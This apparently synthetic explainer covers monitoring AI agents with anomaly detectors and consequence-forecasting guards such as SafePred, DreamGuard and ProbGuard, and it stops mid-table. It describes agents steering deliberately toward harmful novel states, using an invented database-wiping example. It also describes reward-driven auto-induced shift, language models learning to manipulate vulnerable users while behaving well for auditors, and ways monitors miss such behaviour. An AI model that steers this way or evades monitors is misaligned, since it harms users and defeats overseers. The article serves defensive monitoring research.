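# Monitoring actions and predicted consequences to catch an AI agent steering toward unusual states

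## Why an input detector warns too late when an agent chooses what it sees

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and picks an action, which partly determines its next observation. It may be a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model with access to a company's computers. Its developers train and test it under a limited range of conditions, and nobody can be sure how it will behave outside that range. Operators therefore often use an anomaly detector, a second program that runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when conditions look unfamiliar.

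The usual kind of detector checks whether the inputs an agent receives are unusual. This makes sense when trouble comes from outside, such as from a broken sensor. It works less well when the agent's own actions lead to the trouble, because the inputs don't look unusual until the agent has already reached the unusual state. Monitoring the agent's actions and their predicted consequences aims to raise the alarm earlier, while somebody can still act on it.

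### The loop and the detector

At step t, the agent is in state sₜ and takes action aₜ. This leads to state sₜ₊₁, where the agent chooses its next action. The sequence of observations and actions is a trajectory, and the part seen so far is its prefix. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from a numerical reward, the rule that picks the actions is called the policy. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, point out that a policy helps to generate its own future inputs. Anomaly detection is usually tested on image classifiers, whose labels don't affect the next image even when they are wrong.

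An input-side anomaly detector scores each observation by how far it lies from a reference distribution, the set of known states or trajectories that defines what counts as usual. Mittag and colleagues used thirty clean flights of a trained agent as the reference distribution for their benchmark in LunarLander, a small simulation in which a craft has to land using three engines.

The score can be simple. The Mahalanobis distance, z = (x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ), measures how far an observation x is from the average in units of ordinary variation. Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference data, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. A density score, z = −log(p̂(x) + ε), uses p̂(x), an estimate of how common x is in the reference data, and rises as x gets rarer. The builder sets a threshold h, often at a high percentile of the scores from clean runs, and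 the detector fires whenever the score reaches h. A lower threshold catches more but raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a monitor flags.

A novel state is one with little or no support in the reference distribution. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) distinguishes reaching such a state from acting in a changed environment, where the same action in the same state has different results. Detectors built for changed environments compare each observed transition with a predicted one. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes how these detectors can miss an agent that reaches a novel state through perfectly predictable transitions. Adding a score for unfamiliar state–action pairs brought no discernible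 benefit in that paper, but its tests used injected faults, so the result may not hold for an agent that seeks out novel states on purpose.

Alarms come late even for injected faults. In the LunarLander benchmark, the fault began at step 166, with 334 steps remaining. Mean delay ranged from 49 steps, for a detector that summarises recent windows of data, to 272 steps, for one that compares transitions with a learned model. The slowest detector was also the best at ranking faulty steps above clean ones. Its threshold was the highest score seen in clean validation data, so most faulty steps had suspiciously high scores that still fell below it. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 95% of the faulty steps would have meant flagging about 38% of the clean ones, and no other detector in the benchmark did better. A later detector from the same group reduced this to 13% in tests on six environments,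 including LunarLander, with a smaller set of faults.

Gradual drift is the fault most like slow steering. The simulated physics changes over 200 steps and is almost normal at first. The fastest detector took 81 steps on average to detect it, and the one with the best ranking took 326.

### Ten ordinary steps

Suppose a software agent does nightly maintenance on a firm's customer records, which exist as one live database and one backup. (The example and its numbers are invented.) After every step, the agent receives a status page showing how many copies of the records exist and how many jobs are waiting. The detector has a reference set of 10,000 such pages from earlier nights. It uses the density score with natural logarithms and ε = 0.0001, and fires at a score of 6 or more, so it flags any page that appears fewer than 24 times in that set.

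| Step | Action | Status page afterwards | Times in the record | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Reads the task list, checks disk space, tests the backup, closes finished jobs | 2 copies, 0 jobs | 7,000 | 0.36 |
| 5 | Deletes the backup, as it does every week before writing a new one | 1 copy, 0 jobs | 1,000 | 2.30 |
| 6–7 | Queues the wipe of a disk, then checks the queue | 1 copy, 1 job | 500 | 2.99 |
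| 8 | Confirms the wipe, and the hosting company locks the disk | 1 copy, 1 job | 500 | 2.99 |
| 9 | Reads the error log | 1 copy, 1 job | 500 | 2.99 |
| 10 | Files the nightly summary, and the wipe runs | 0 copies, 0 jobs | 0 | 9.21 |

The wipes queued on earlier nights were for retired disks. This one is for the disk that holds the live database, but the page shows only the number of jobs, not which disks they will wipe. Once the hosting company locks the disk, nobody can cancel the wipe or copy the records off the disk.

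Counting the starting page as the first state, the tenth action produces the eleventh state, which is the only novel one. The detector first fires on that state, when the records are already gone. The alarm's lead time, the number of steps between it and the event it is meant to prevent, is zero. Step 8 is the last step at which stopping the agent would help, and an alarm just before it would have had a lead time of three steps.

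If the operator lowered the threshold to 2.99, the detector would fire at step 6, but it would also have fired on at least 500 harmless pages in the record. A better repair is a status page that names the disk, which might well have exposed this plan. However, that would work only because the designer thought of disks. Step 8 is dangerous because of what happens two steps later, and a detector that scores present states does not take later events into account.

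The table doesn't show whether the agent meant to destroy the records. An agent steers deliberately when it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about a novel state, rather than reaching that state as a side effect. Experiments can partly settle whether learning systems do this, and some of those experiments are surprisingly small.

### Shifts that a system causes itself

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in the distribution of a system's inputs that the system's own actions cause. Their running example is a news recommender whose owner judges it by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can do better on this measure by improving its predictions or by changing its audience until the audience is easier to predict. When a crash-prediction program trained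 on summer data encounters snow, the shift is not auto-induced, because the program did not cause the snow. Auto-induced shift can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by making collisions rarer.

In the neighbouring field of performative prediction, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the distribution that a model with parameters θ faces after its own deployment. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, add that in practice the world usually also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. So even determining whether the model caused a shift takes more than looking at its inputs.

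Krueger and colleagues studied when a learning algorithm exploits such shifts. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and experience, the learner would come to show the behaviour more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually shows the behaviour. A weak learner may fail to pursue a revealed incentive, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether an incentive is hidden. They therefore built two "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

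In one test, a learner makes two predictions at every step. Both targets are random numbers centred on zero, so zero is the best guess for each. However, guessing above 0.5 for the second target removes all randomness from the first target on the next step. This guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by the first target's entire variance one step later. A learner that minimises only present error has no reason to make this guess.

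In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperated last time, it earns 0 for cooperating and ½ for defecting. If it defected last time, it earns −1 for cooperating and −½ for defecting. Defecting therefore always raises the immediate reward by ½ and lowers the next step's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future reward to zero, so the agent should always defect, and they count mostly cooperating as a failure.

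Ordinary algorithms almost always passed both tests. Then they added meta-learning, a second learning process wrapped around the first. The version they used most, population-based training, runs many learners in parallel and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and short intervals between overwrites, learners often failed both tests, even though the reward had not changed.

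The failures occur partly because the outer process takes more future reward into account than the inner one. When the outer process was a different algorithm that summed reward over the whole interval, failures appeared only with intervals longer than one step. But population-based training failed even at an interval of one step, where it looks no further ahead than the inner process. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so it receives the better reward and gets copied.

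Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, produced the same effect without meta-learning. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled into mostly cooperating, and the effect persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. This required a contrived start, with one planted memory of a bad defection and the first state fixed at "cooperate". Without some such setup, the agent always learned to defect. The result is best read as showing that the effect can happen, and it does not establish how often it would in practice.

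The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through parallel copies of the environment, so that the next learner in a copy gets the benefit of whatever the previous one invested there. This reduced the behaviour in the unit tests to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, except in small populations with very short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Q-learning passed every run. The remedy did not work in a simulated recommender.

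In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran that simulation and found that swapping slowed the drift in users' tastes at first but led to more of it by the end. Because learners return to the same copy after a while, swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it. Swapping also made the recommender more accurate, which itself speeds up drift in this simulation. Entirely random recommendations caused some drift as well.

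Short-sighted training is still used as a safety measure. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent on the reward for its next action alone, to prevent multi-step reward hacking (getting reward in ways the designers did not intend), and puts the foresight into a separate approval signal. Given the unit test results, a developer who relies on this would want to check the whole training process, including outer loops. Work on language models also gives reason for caution. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on simulated user ratings. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with the others, so a check on a random sample of conversations would mostly find good behaviour.

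### Accident, by-product or aim

The maintenance agent could have ended up with an empty database for different reasons. It may have confused two disk names, in which case the shift is an accident. It may earn reward for freeing disk space, and have wiped the live disk because it was the fullest. The loss of the records is then a by-product, because the agent would have earned the same reward by freeing the space and keeping them. Or it may earn reward for a low count of failed customer look-ups, and have deleted the records so that there would be no look-ups to fail. The agent then sought the shift. Formal definitions of intention make the distinction between a by-product and a sought shift more precise.

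An input score cannot separate these cases, however it is tuned, because it depends only on the observations. If three agents produce the same ten status pages, they get the same ten scores, whatever their reasons for acting. Yet the right response differs. Correcting a disk name deals with the accident, but an agent that seeks the empty database may well find another way there once somebody blocks the first.

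Accepting a loss now for a gain later is better evidence of steering than an odd observation is, and the unit tests rely on this, but it is not proof. The Q-learning agent that kept cooperating acted as if it were trading present reward for future reward, but it gave no weight to the future and did not forecast it. A correlation in its own history was enough to produce the behaviour. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes auto-induced shift as something a system does in pursuit of reward, whereas the original definition covers any shift that the system's behaviour causes, including accidental ones.

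An operator who wants an earlier warning, or some idea of the reason for it, can monitor four other things. The first is a forecast of where a proposed action is likely to lead, made before the agent takes it. The second is the novelty of the forecast states, which the operator can score in much the same way as that of present states. The third is the agent's aim, which the operator can sometimes infer from its past actions while it is still some steps from the state it is heading for. The fourth is any plan or reasoning the agent writes down, which a second model can rate for suspiciousness.

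## Forecasting where an action will lead

To save the records in the maintenance example, the operator needed to know before step 8 what confirming the wipe would lead to. An action monitor, which judges what an agent does or proposes to do, can provide this information if it includes a forecast. Software between the agent and its tools holds each proposed action while a predictor uses the current state and the action to estimate what is likely to follow. A rule, a second model or a person then judges the forecast before the action runs, goes back to the agent for revision, or is blocked.

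A world model predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action, ŝₜ₊₁ = W(sₜ, aₜ). A forecast's prediction horizon is the number of steps ahead it covers. A one-step forecast requires only a model of how the environment responds, but a longer one also requires predicting the agent's actions, because the state after next depends on an action the agent hasn't chosen yet. Just before step 8 of the maintenance run, a one-step forecast would still show one copy of the records and one waiting job. The empty database would appear only in a three-step forecast, and only if the predicted actions continue the agent's routine.

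Reading actions also gives the monitor more information. The command that queued the wipe must have named a disk, which the status page does not, and a monitor can look up what is on that disk.

### Four kinds of predictor

The most direct way to forecast an action's outcome is to run it in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) restored a copy of the current state before each decision, ran the proposed action in it and checked the outcome against safety rules. This avoids errors from a predictive model for that action. However, the copy has to behave like the original, which is easy to achieve for a folder of files but hard for anything that involves outsiders, such as the hosting company that locks the disk. A trial also covers only the actions it runs, so a trial of step 8 alone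 would have ended with one copy and one job, as before.

A language model can forecast an action's consequences without a copy of the environment. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to monitor agents that operate a computer through its screen. It prompts a general-purpose model with a description of the screen, the proposed action, the task, up to seven recent steps and a list of written safety policies. The model predicts the immediate changes to the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether anyone can undo it. It then lists the policies that these consequences would violate, and a fixed rule turns the list into a risk score. If the score is above a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action.

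Chen and colleagues describe a case in which an agent setting up a Python project changes the computer's own version of Python. The project then runs, but the package manager and other services that rely on the old version break. Predicting this takes general knowledge about computers, which a language model has even if it has never observed this agent. The model also writes its forecasts in words, so a person can check them.

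For the long-range part of its forecast, SafePred makes a general judgement about where the action tends to lead, without simulating the run step by step. Chen and colleagues argue against such simulation because predicted screens drift away from real ones, and because an attacker or a change in the environment can introduce a new risk at any point.

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a much smaller predictor on recorded runs. The predictor compresses what the agent has seen and done so far into a latent state, a fixed-size list of numbers, and uses the proposed action to predict the next latent state. It first learns to predict a numerical summary of the next observation. Then it learns from labelled runs to compute two scores from the predicted state, one for harm in the coming step and one for harm that is building up. The training target for the second score is 1 at the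 first harmful step and just before it, shrinks exponentially for earlier steps, and is zero outside a fixed window. DreamGuard too predicts only one state ahead, and relies on a learned association for anything further off.

DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the run has been, while SafePred took between 7 and 19 seconds in the same tests. But DreamGuard needs labelled runs, including some that went wrong, and people can't read its latent states. Lin and colleagues also tested a version that scored the current state instead of the predicted one. On a benchmark of security risks, this version flagged about as many unsafe runs as DreamGuard (76.1% against 77.2%), but its false-positive rate was 25.4%, compared with DreamGuard's 9.8%. This is fairly direct evidence that forecasting helps, although the version without it flagged 43.2% of unsafe runs before the harmful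 step, compared with 34.8% for DreamGuard.

The fourth kind of predictor, a Markov chain, discards most of the detail but gives an explicit probability that anyone can recalculate.

### A Markov chain, worked through

A Markov chain is a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them. The builder learns these probabilities by counting moves in past runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), originally named Pro2Guard, describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an expert. In its household example, the records contain 184 moves from the state where the robot is in the kitchen and the stove is off. The stove came on in 31 of them, so that move has a probability of 16.85%. A program can then calculate the chance of ever reaching a given state from any other, which is called a reachability check.

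Take an invented software agent with four states: ordinary work, privileged access, finished, and a novel state. From ordinary work, the agent finishes with probability 0.6 or gains privileged access with probability 0.4. From privileged access, it reaches the novel state with probability 0.3 or returns to work with probability 0.7. Let w be the chance of ever reaching the novel state from ordinary work, and a the chance from privileged access. Then

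w = 0.4a

a = 0.3 + 0.7w

Putting the second equation into the first gives w = 0.12 + 0.28w, so w = 0.12 / 0.72, or about 17%, and so a is about 42%. With an alarm threshold of, say, 25%, the monitor lets ordinary work pass and flags the action that gains access. The flag comes at least two steps before the novel state, which the agent can't reach without a further action.

The monitor in this example catches every run that ends in the novel state, because they all pass through privileged access. But 40% of runs gain privileged access and only 17% end in the novel state, so the monitor wrongly flags 23% of all runs, or 28% of the harmless ones. More data wouldn't help, since the probabilities in the example are exactly right. "Privileged access" covers both an agent repairing a file permission and an agent heading for the novel state. The 42% chance of reaching the novel state after gaining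 access is an average over the two.

Deliberate steering makes this worse because the calculation assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, but an agent's aim also affects its next move. Wang and Wei name this assumption as a main threat to their results, and note that their statistical guarantees don't cover a badly chosen set of states.

The builder also has to estimate the probability of 0.3. Ordinary runs contain few or no examples of the move that leads to a novel state, so the builder would need to count moves in other runs, such as tests in which the agent did reach that state. Wang and Wei partly fill this gap by adding one imaginary observation of every move that their rules allow, which gives an unseen move a small probability instead of zero. But the chain still omits any state that nobody thought to describe.

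ProbGuard raises an alarm when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. In tests on seven driving-simulator scenarios, with 30 runs to learn from in each, the longest average warning before a violation was 38.66 seconds, at a threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, the monitor also raised an alarm on 100% of the safe test scenarios. At 0.5, it raised false alarms on 75% of them. At 0.3, it raised none, but the warnings ranged from 15.84 seconds down to 0.01, and in three of the seven scenarios they were shorter than one second. An operator who can't tolerate constant false alarms should therefore expect a useful warning in roughly half of such scenarios.

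*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) builds a similar chain for office and programming agents. Its states record the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. Rules then turn these into five risk levels, the last of which is a violation. Exposure to data and tools can rise but never fall, and there is no state for a finished task, so in this model every agent eventually commits a violation. *SafetyDrift* therefore calculates the chance of a violation within a few steps. Within five steps, the chance was 85% from the second-lowest risk level in communication tasks, and below 5% from any level in system administration and debugging.

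The monitor caught 94.7% of the violations in 72 test runs, on average 3.7 steps ahead, with a false-positive rate of 11.8%. A language model judging each step by itself caught 52.6%, with 38.2% false positives. This is weak evidence that a chain can forecast trouble from an agent's actions, because the kind of task nearly determines whether a run ends in a violation. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs ended in one, compared with 6 of the other 157. By these counts, flagging every communication and data-handling task without looking at any actions would catch 97% of the violations, with 12% false positives. A second weakness is that the rules that define the monitor's states also largely determine what counts as a violation.

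### How errors build up

Suppose a predictor is right about each step 95% of the time and its errors are independent. Its chance of being right about n steps in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 60% for ten steps and 21% for thirty. Real errors are rarely independent, though. A predictor that simulates step by step feeds each forecast into the next, so one mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

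However, a monitor only needs to estimate the chance of ending up in a bad state, and many paths lead to the same state. The chain in *SafetyDrift* predicted the next state correctly 75.3% of the time, which, multiplied over five steps, would leave a 24% chance of getting all five right. When Dhodapkar and Pishori had it use the previous state as well as the current one, its accuracy rose to 81.6%, but the monitor caught the same share of violations with the same false-positive rate.

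Mathematicians have worked out how much small errors in the estimated probabilities of single moves in a Markov chain can distort the long-run probability. Wang and Wei calculate this amplification factor for their chains. It was between 1 and 481 for household tasks, where a robot moves steadily from one stage to the next, and between ten million and a hundred million for driving. A simulated car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so the long-run probability depends on a few rare moves whose probabilities are hard to estimate. Wang and Wei used 30 runs per chain, but they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 to guarantee those forecasts to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, even under a weaker guarantee that treats unseen moves as impossible.

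Zhao and colleagues measured the loss directly in language models. They used recorded runs from two test environments: HarnessAudit, a set of digital workflows with rules about access and information flow, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. They gave seven models a run up to some point and the next proposed action, and had them predict whether the action at a given later step would break a safety rule. Counting the proposed action as the first step, the horizon went up to six steps in the workflows and three in the household tasks.

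Recall, the share of risky steps that the predictor flags, is a more useful measure than overall accuracy because most steps are harmless. If 10 steps in 100 are risky, a predictor that never flags anything is right 90% of the time. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step, even where accuracy stayed about the same. Models also became worse at naming the rule that the agent would break.

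The decline was uneven. Some household results recovered at later steps, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a comparatively steady recall when it judged the later step directly. Neither judging the later step directly nor simulating every step on the way was clearly better. With Qwen3.5-27B, simulation gave higher accuracy at six steps but lower recall, which is a bad trade for a monitor. Giving the predictor the full rules for the task, rather than general guidance or rules from other tasks, could improve recall without giving the highest accuracy.

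The scoring is harsher than most operators would need. If a predictor expects a leak at the fourth step but it happens at the third, the predictor gets both steps wrong, even though its warning would have been useful. The predictor also has to guess which of several possible actions the agent went on to take. Part of the measured loss therefore comes from uncertainty about the agent, which a better model of the environment would not remove. Still, the results give little reason to trust a language model's forecast of a specific event several steps away.

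### Whether forecasts make agents safer

Because a poor forecast can still help an agent and a good one can go unused, Zhao and colleagues tested agents in three settings in both environments. In the first, agents had no forecasts. In the second, they could consult a predictor whenever they chose and could ignore it. In the third, a gate checked each eligible action and sent it back for revision if the predicted risk was too high. The same language model normally served as both agent and predictor. Whether a monitor should block actions or only advise is a separate question about responding to alarms.

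Each cell in the table gives the results without forecasts, with optional forecasts and with the gate, in that order. The safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each breach of the rules on tools, resources and information. Safe success is the share of household runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks.

| Agent | Workflows: safety score | Workflows: task completion | Household: safe success |
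|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 24.2% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 20.0% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 28.9% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 22.0% / 26.0% |

In the workflows, the gate raised the safety score of all four agents by between 3 and 10 points, though task completion fell clearly for two of them. In the household, it helped one agent and left the other three no better or worse. Optional forecasts made no consistent difference anywhere. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent but used two other models as predictors, the workflows showed the same pattern, with optional forecasts lowering the safety score and the gate raising it.

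Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the predictor in the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when it had the option, so no forecast caused the drop. Several of the other differences in the household column are smaller than 5.5 points.

Agents that did consult the predictor often changed their next action without making it safer. In the workflows, they changed it after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0% to 20%. Some agents treated a forecast of zero risk as permission. In one run, an agent drafted a compliance report, asked for a forecast because filing it would be irreversible, received a risk score of zero and filed it. The benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

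The gate could also fail. In a household task, an agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The predictor blocked this and recommended switching off the strip, which the simulation didn't allow. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although it had noted that the strip was still live. The gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

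The gate also increased the use of tokens, the units of text for which language models are billed. In the workflows it used 850,448 tokens per task on average, 6.31 times as many as without forecasts, and in the household it used 3.15 times as many. These counts include the forecasts, repeated copies of the history and the rules, and the agent's revisions.

### Scrambled and inverted forecasts

If a gate improves safety because its forecasts are good, spoiling the forecasts should undo the improvement. Zhao and colleagues spoiled them in five ways. They removed the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, damaged its key words, replaced it with filler of the same length, or inverted the whole forecast so that risky actions appeared safe and safe actions appeared risky.

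When unrelated text replaced the explanation, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score in the workflows rose by 3.5 points compared with the normal gate, while task completion fell by 10.5. GLM-5.3-Flash also scored higher on safety and lower on completion when the explanation was missing, unrelated or damaged. Gemini-3.7-Flash got worse on both. Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist when the forecast has lost its meaning. Their conclusion holds for the explanations, but in these four tests the gate still received the predictor's original yes-or-no judgement. The results therefore mainly show that the agents didn't need the explanations, and don't establish whether the judgement helped.

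Inversion did change the judgement. Qwen3.5-27B then scored 90.1 on safety, higher than with correct forecasts, and 13.7 on task completion. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 on safety and 4.7 on completion. This is probably because most proposed actions are harmless, so an inverted gate blocks most of what the agent tries and leaves it few chances to break rules.

Replacing forecasts with sandbox trials raised the safety score for only one of the three agents tested, Gemini-3.7-Flash, from 72.2 to 82.4. The score fell slightly for the other two, from 85.1 to 84.7 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 74.5 to 73.8 for GLM-5.3-Flash. A trial shows what the proposed action really does in the copy, so if prediction errors had been the main problem, safety should have improved markedly for these two agents as well. Evidently, later steps can still cause trouble even when the result of one step is known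 correctly.

### Reading the published safety gains

A higher safety score doesn't prove that a monitor's forecasts are accurate, since a monitor whose forecasts are exactly wrong can also achieve one. Evaluations need to report task completion alongside the safety score, and preferably compare the monitor with one that blocks the same number of actions at random.

ProbGuard's household results allow a rough version of that comparison. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed their task. With the strictest version, which stops the run when it predicts trouble, 2.60% were unsafe and 10.42% completed their task. Stopping runs at random should reduce both figures by about the same proportion. Here the unsafe rate fell to 6% of its unmonitored level and the completion rate to 18%, so the forecasts were somewhat informative, but most of the 93.6% reduction in unsafe runs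 came from stopping nearly everything. A version that warned the agent and let it reconsider did much better overall, with 14.07% of runs unsafe and 47.74% completed.

In SafePred's own results, both safety and task success improved, which doesn't fit the pattern of a monitor that only blocks actions. With GPT-4o as the agent, compliance with safety policies rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on the OS-Harm benchmark and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP. Task success rose from 22.0% to 35.0% on OS-Harm and from 63.1% to 97.6% on WASP. SafePred also rewrites the agent's plan, and much of the gain may come from that. When Chen and colleagues removed either the plan revision or the long-term forecast, results on the tasks with delayed risks fell to about the level of an agent with no monitor.

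Those tasks are also the ones where forecasting ought to matter most, but the evidence from them is limited. There were only 44, and compliance was already 93.2% without a monitor, so the rise to 100% amounts to three tasks. A general safety instruction in the agent's prompt also achieved 100% compliance, but the agent then completed hardly anything. WASP consists of attacks that use text planted on web pages, and a monitor can often recognise these attacks without forecasting. When Chen and colleagues had several monitors label individual steps on WASP as safe or unsafe, SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, with 4.5% false positives. The best two monitors that don't forecast were right 89.5% and 89.4% of the time.

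SafePred did worse than guessing outside its own benchmarks. When Lin and colleagues ran it on the *SafetyDrift* tasks, it flagged 37.0% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones. This may understate what SafePred can do, because they were comparing it with their own competing system, and the agents called tools rather than operating a screen. But the result suggests that the 97.6% is specific to the setting.

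DreamGuard flagged 96.3% of the unsafe runs on the same tasks, each time before the first harmful step, with 3.7% false positives. Lin and colleagues had trained it on these tasks, though they tested it on separate runs. Since it also receives the task instruction, it may partly have learned which kinds of task go wrong. In unfamiliar settings, it still recognised trouble reasonably well but was much less able to do so in advance. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark it had not been trained on, it flagged 77.2% of unsafe runs, but it fired before the harmful step in only 34.8% of them. On AgentDojo, also new to it, it flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, it reached a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the agent's usefulness, the best balance among the monitors that Lin and colleagues compared.

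### Violations are not novelty

All of these monitors forecast whether an agent will break a rule or cause a harm that somebody has already defined, which is different from forecasting whether it will reach a novel state. An agent that emails customer data to the wrong address breaks a rule in a familiar way. An agent may also reach a state that has not occurred in any earlier run and that no policy covers, because nobody imagined it. The error rates above therefore don't carry over to a monitor that looks for unusual states.

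The forecasts themselves might show whether an action leads to an unusual state. A sandbox produces an actual state, and DreamGuard's latent states are lists of numbers, so a program can measure how far either lies from known examples, much as some robot failure monitors do with their own forecasts. SafePred's descriptions are text, which must first be converted into numbers. A Markov chain is the least suitable because it can only forecast states that its builder has listed. Any of these predictors would have to be accurate about unfamiliar states in particular, which are the ones it has had the least data to learn from.

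## Scoring how unusual the predicted states are

A predicted-novelty score measures how far forecast states lie from a reference distribution. Builders can calculate it in several ways.

### From a forecast to a number

Most systems measure distance in a latent space, where an encoder has turned each observation into a list of numbers. Two camera images of the same robot can differ in thousands of pixels because somebody moved a lamp, and a good encoder ignores the lamp. The simplest score is the distance from a forecast latent state ẑ to the nearest latent state z in the reference set R:

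d(ẑ) = min ‖ẑ − z‖, over all z in R

The Mahalanobis distance and the density score also work with ẑ in place of the observation. The Mahalanobis distance is measured from a single average, so if the reference data form two separate clusters, a point halfway between them can score as ordinary even though no known state lies there. The nearest-neighbour distance doesn't have this problem, but the monitor has to store and search the reference set.

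Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, built an early monitor of this kind for robot arms. At each step, the robot's policy picks an action, a world model predicts the next latent state, and the process repeats from that state for ten steps. The monitor does this 200 times to get 200 predicted futures. It measures how far the predicted states lie from the nearest states in a set of human demonstrations, averages these distances over the futures, and requests human supervision if the average is above 0.06. Because the monitor can run the agent's policy, its predictions reflect how the agent tends to act.

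Averaging can hide a rare but serious outcome. Suppose that 190 of the 200 futures stay at a distance of 0.02 and the other ten end up at 0.5. The average is 0.044, so the monitor raises no alarm despite a 5% chance of reaching a very unfamiliar state. To catch such cases, an operator could instead measure the share of futures that cross a distance threshold at any step, and set the alarm at, say, 2%.

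Random network distillation avoids storing the reference set. It uses two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, and the builder trains the predictor network f to reproduce its outputs on the reference data. The score for an input x is the remaining gap between them:

s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The gap is small on familiar inputs because f was trained on similar ones, and it is usually larger on unfamiliar inputs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use this score in FIPER, a failure monitor for robots that learn from demonstrations. FIPER scores the robot's current observations, but a builder could apply the same formula to predicted latent states. FIPER also adds up the scores from recent steps, since robots often recover from a single odd observation. When Römer and colleagues used only the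 current step, the monitor flagged most of the successful runs.

The choice of latent space largely determines what counts as unusual. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) plotted the features that DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, computes from robot camera images. The features grouped mainly by task, with successful and failed attempts at the same task close together, so distance in that space would mostly indicate that a scene looks new. When they trained an encoder on runs labelled as successes or failures, the late stages of failed runs from different tasks clustered together. This approach requires labelled examples of the kind of state the monitor should detect, and there are none for states that have never occurred.

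### Disagreement as a sign of ignorance

A world model has little or no training data near a novel state, so it may wrongly predict a familiar one. A model trained only on intact databases will probably forecast an intact database even when an action would damage it. That forecast is close to the reference data, so it gets a low score. A better distance measure wouldn't help, because the forecast itself is wrong.

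The builder can train an ensemble of world models on the same data, each from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful, the models learn to make roughly the same forecasts. Where data are scarce, each model extrapolates differently, so their forecasts tend to spread out. A wide spread can therefore show that the forecasts are unreliable, even if none of them is right.

Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2020) use such a test in *MOReL*, a method for learning a policy entirely from recorded data. If fᵢ(s, a) is model i's prediction of what follows from taking action a in state s, the disagreement is the largest distance between any two predictions:

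disc(s, a) = max ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖, over all pairs of models i and j

If the models' predictions disagree by more than a threshold, MOReL marks the state–action pair as unknown. During training, a simulated run that reaches an unknown pair ends there with a penalty, so the policy learns to stay where the models agree. A monitor can use the same test to decide whether to hold an action for review.

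To see how this works, suppose three models forecast what will follow when the maintenance agent confirms a wipe. MOReL compares predictions one step ahead, but here each model runs three steps forward with the same planned actions. Each forecast is a pair of numbers: copies of the customer records, and free disk space in terabytes. (The numbers are invented, and this time the models' input includes the name of the disk.)

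| Proposed action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a retired disk | (1.0, 4.0) | (1.0, 4.1) | (1.1, 4.0) | 0.14 |
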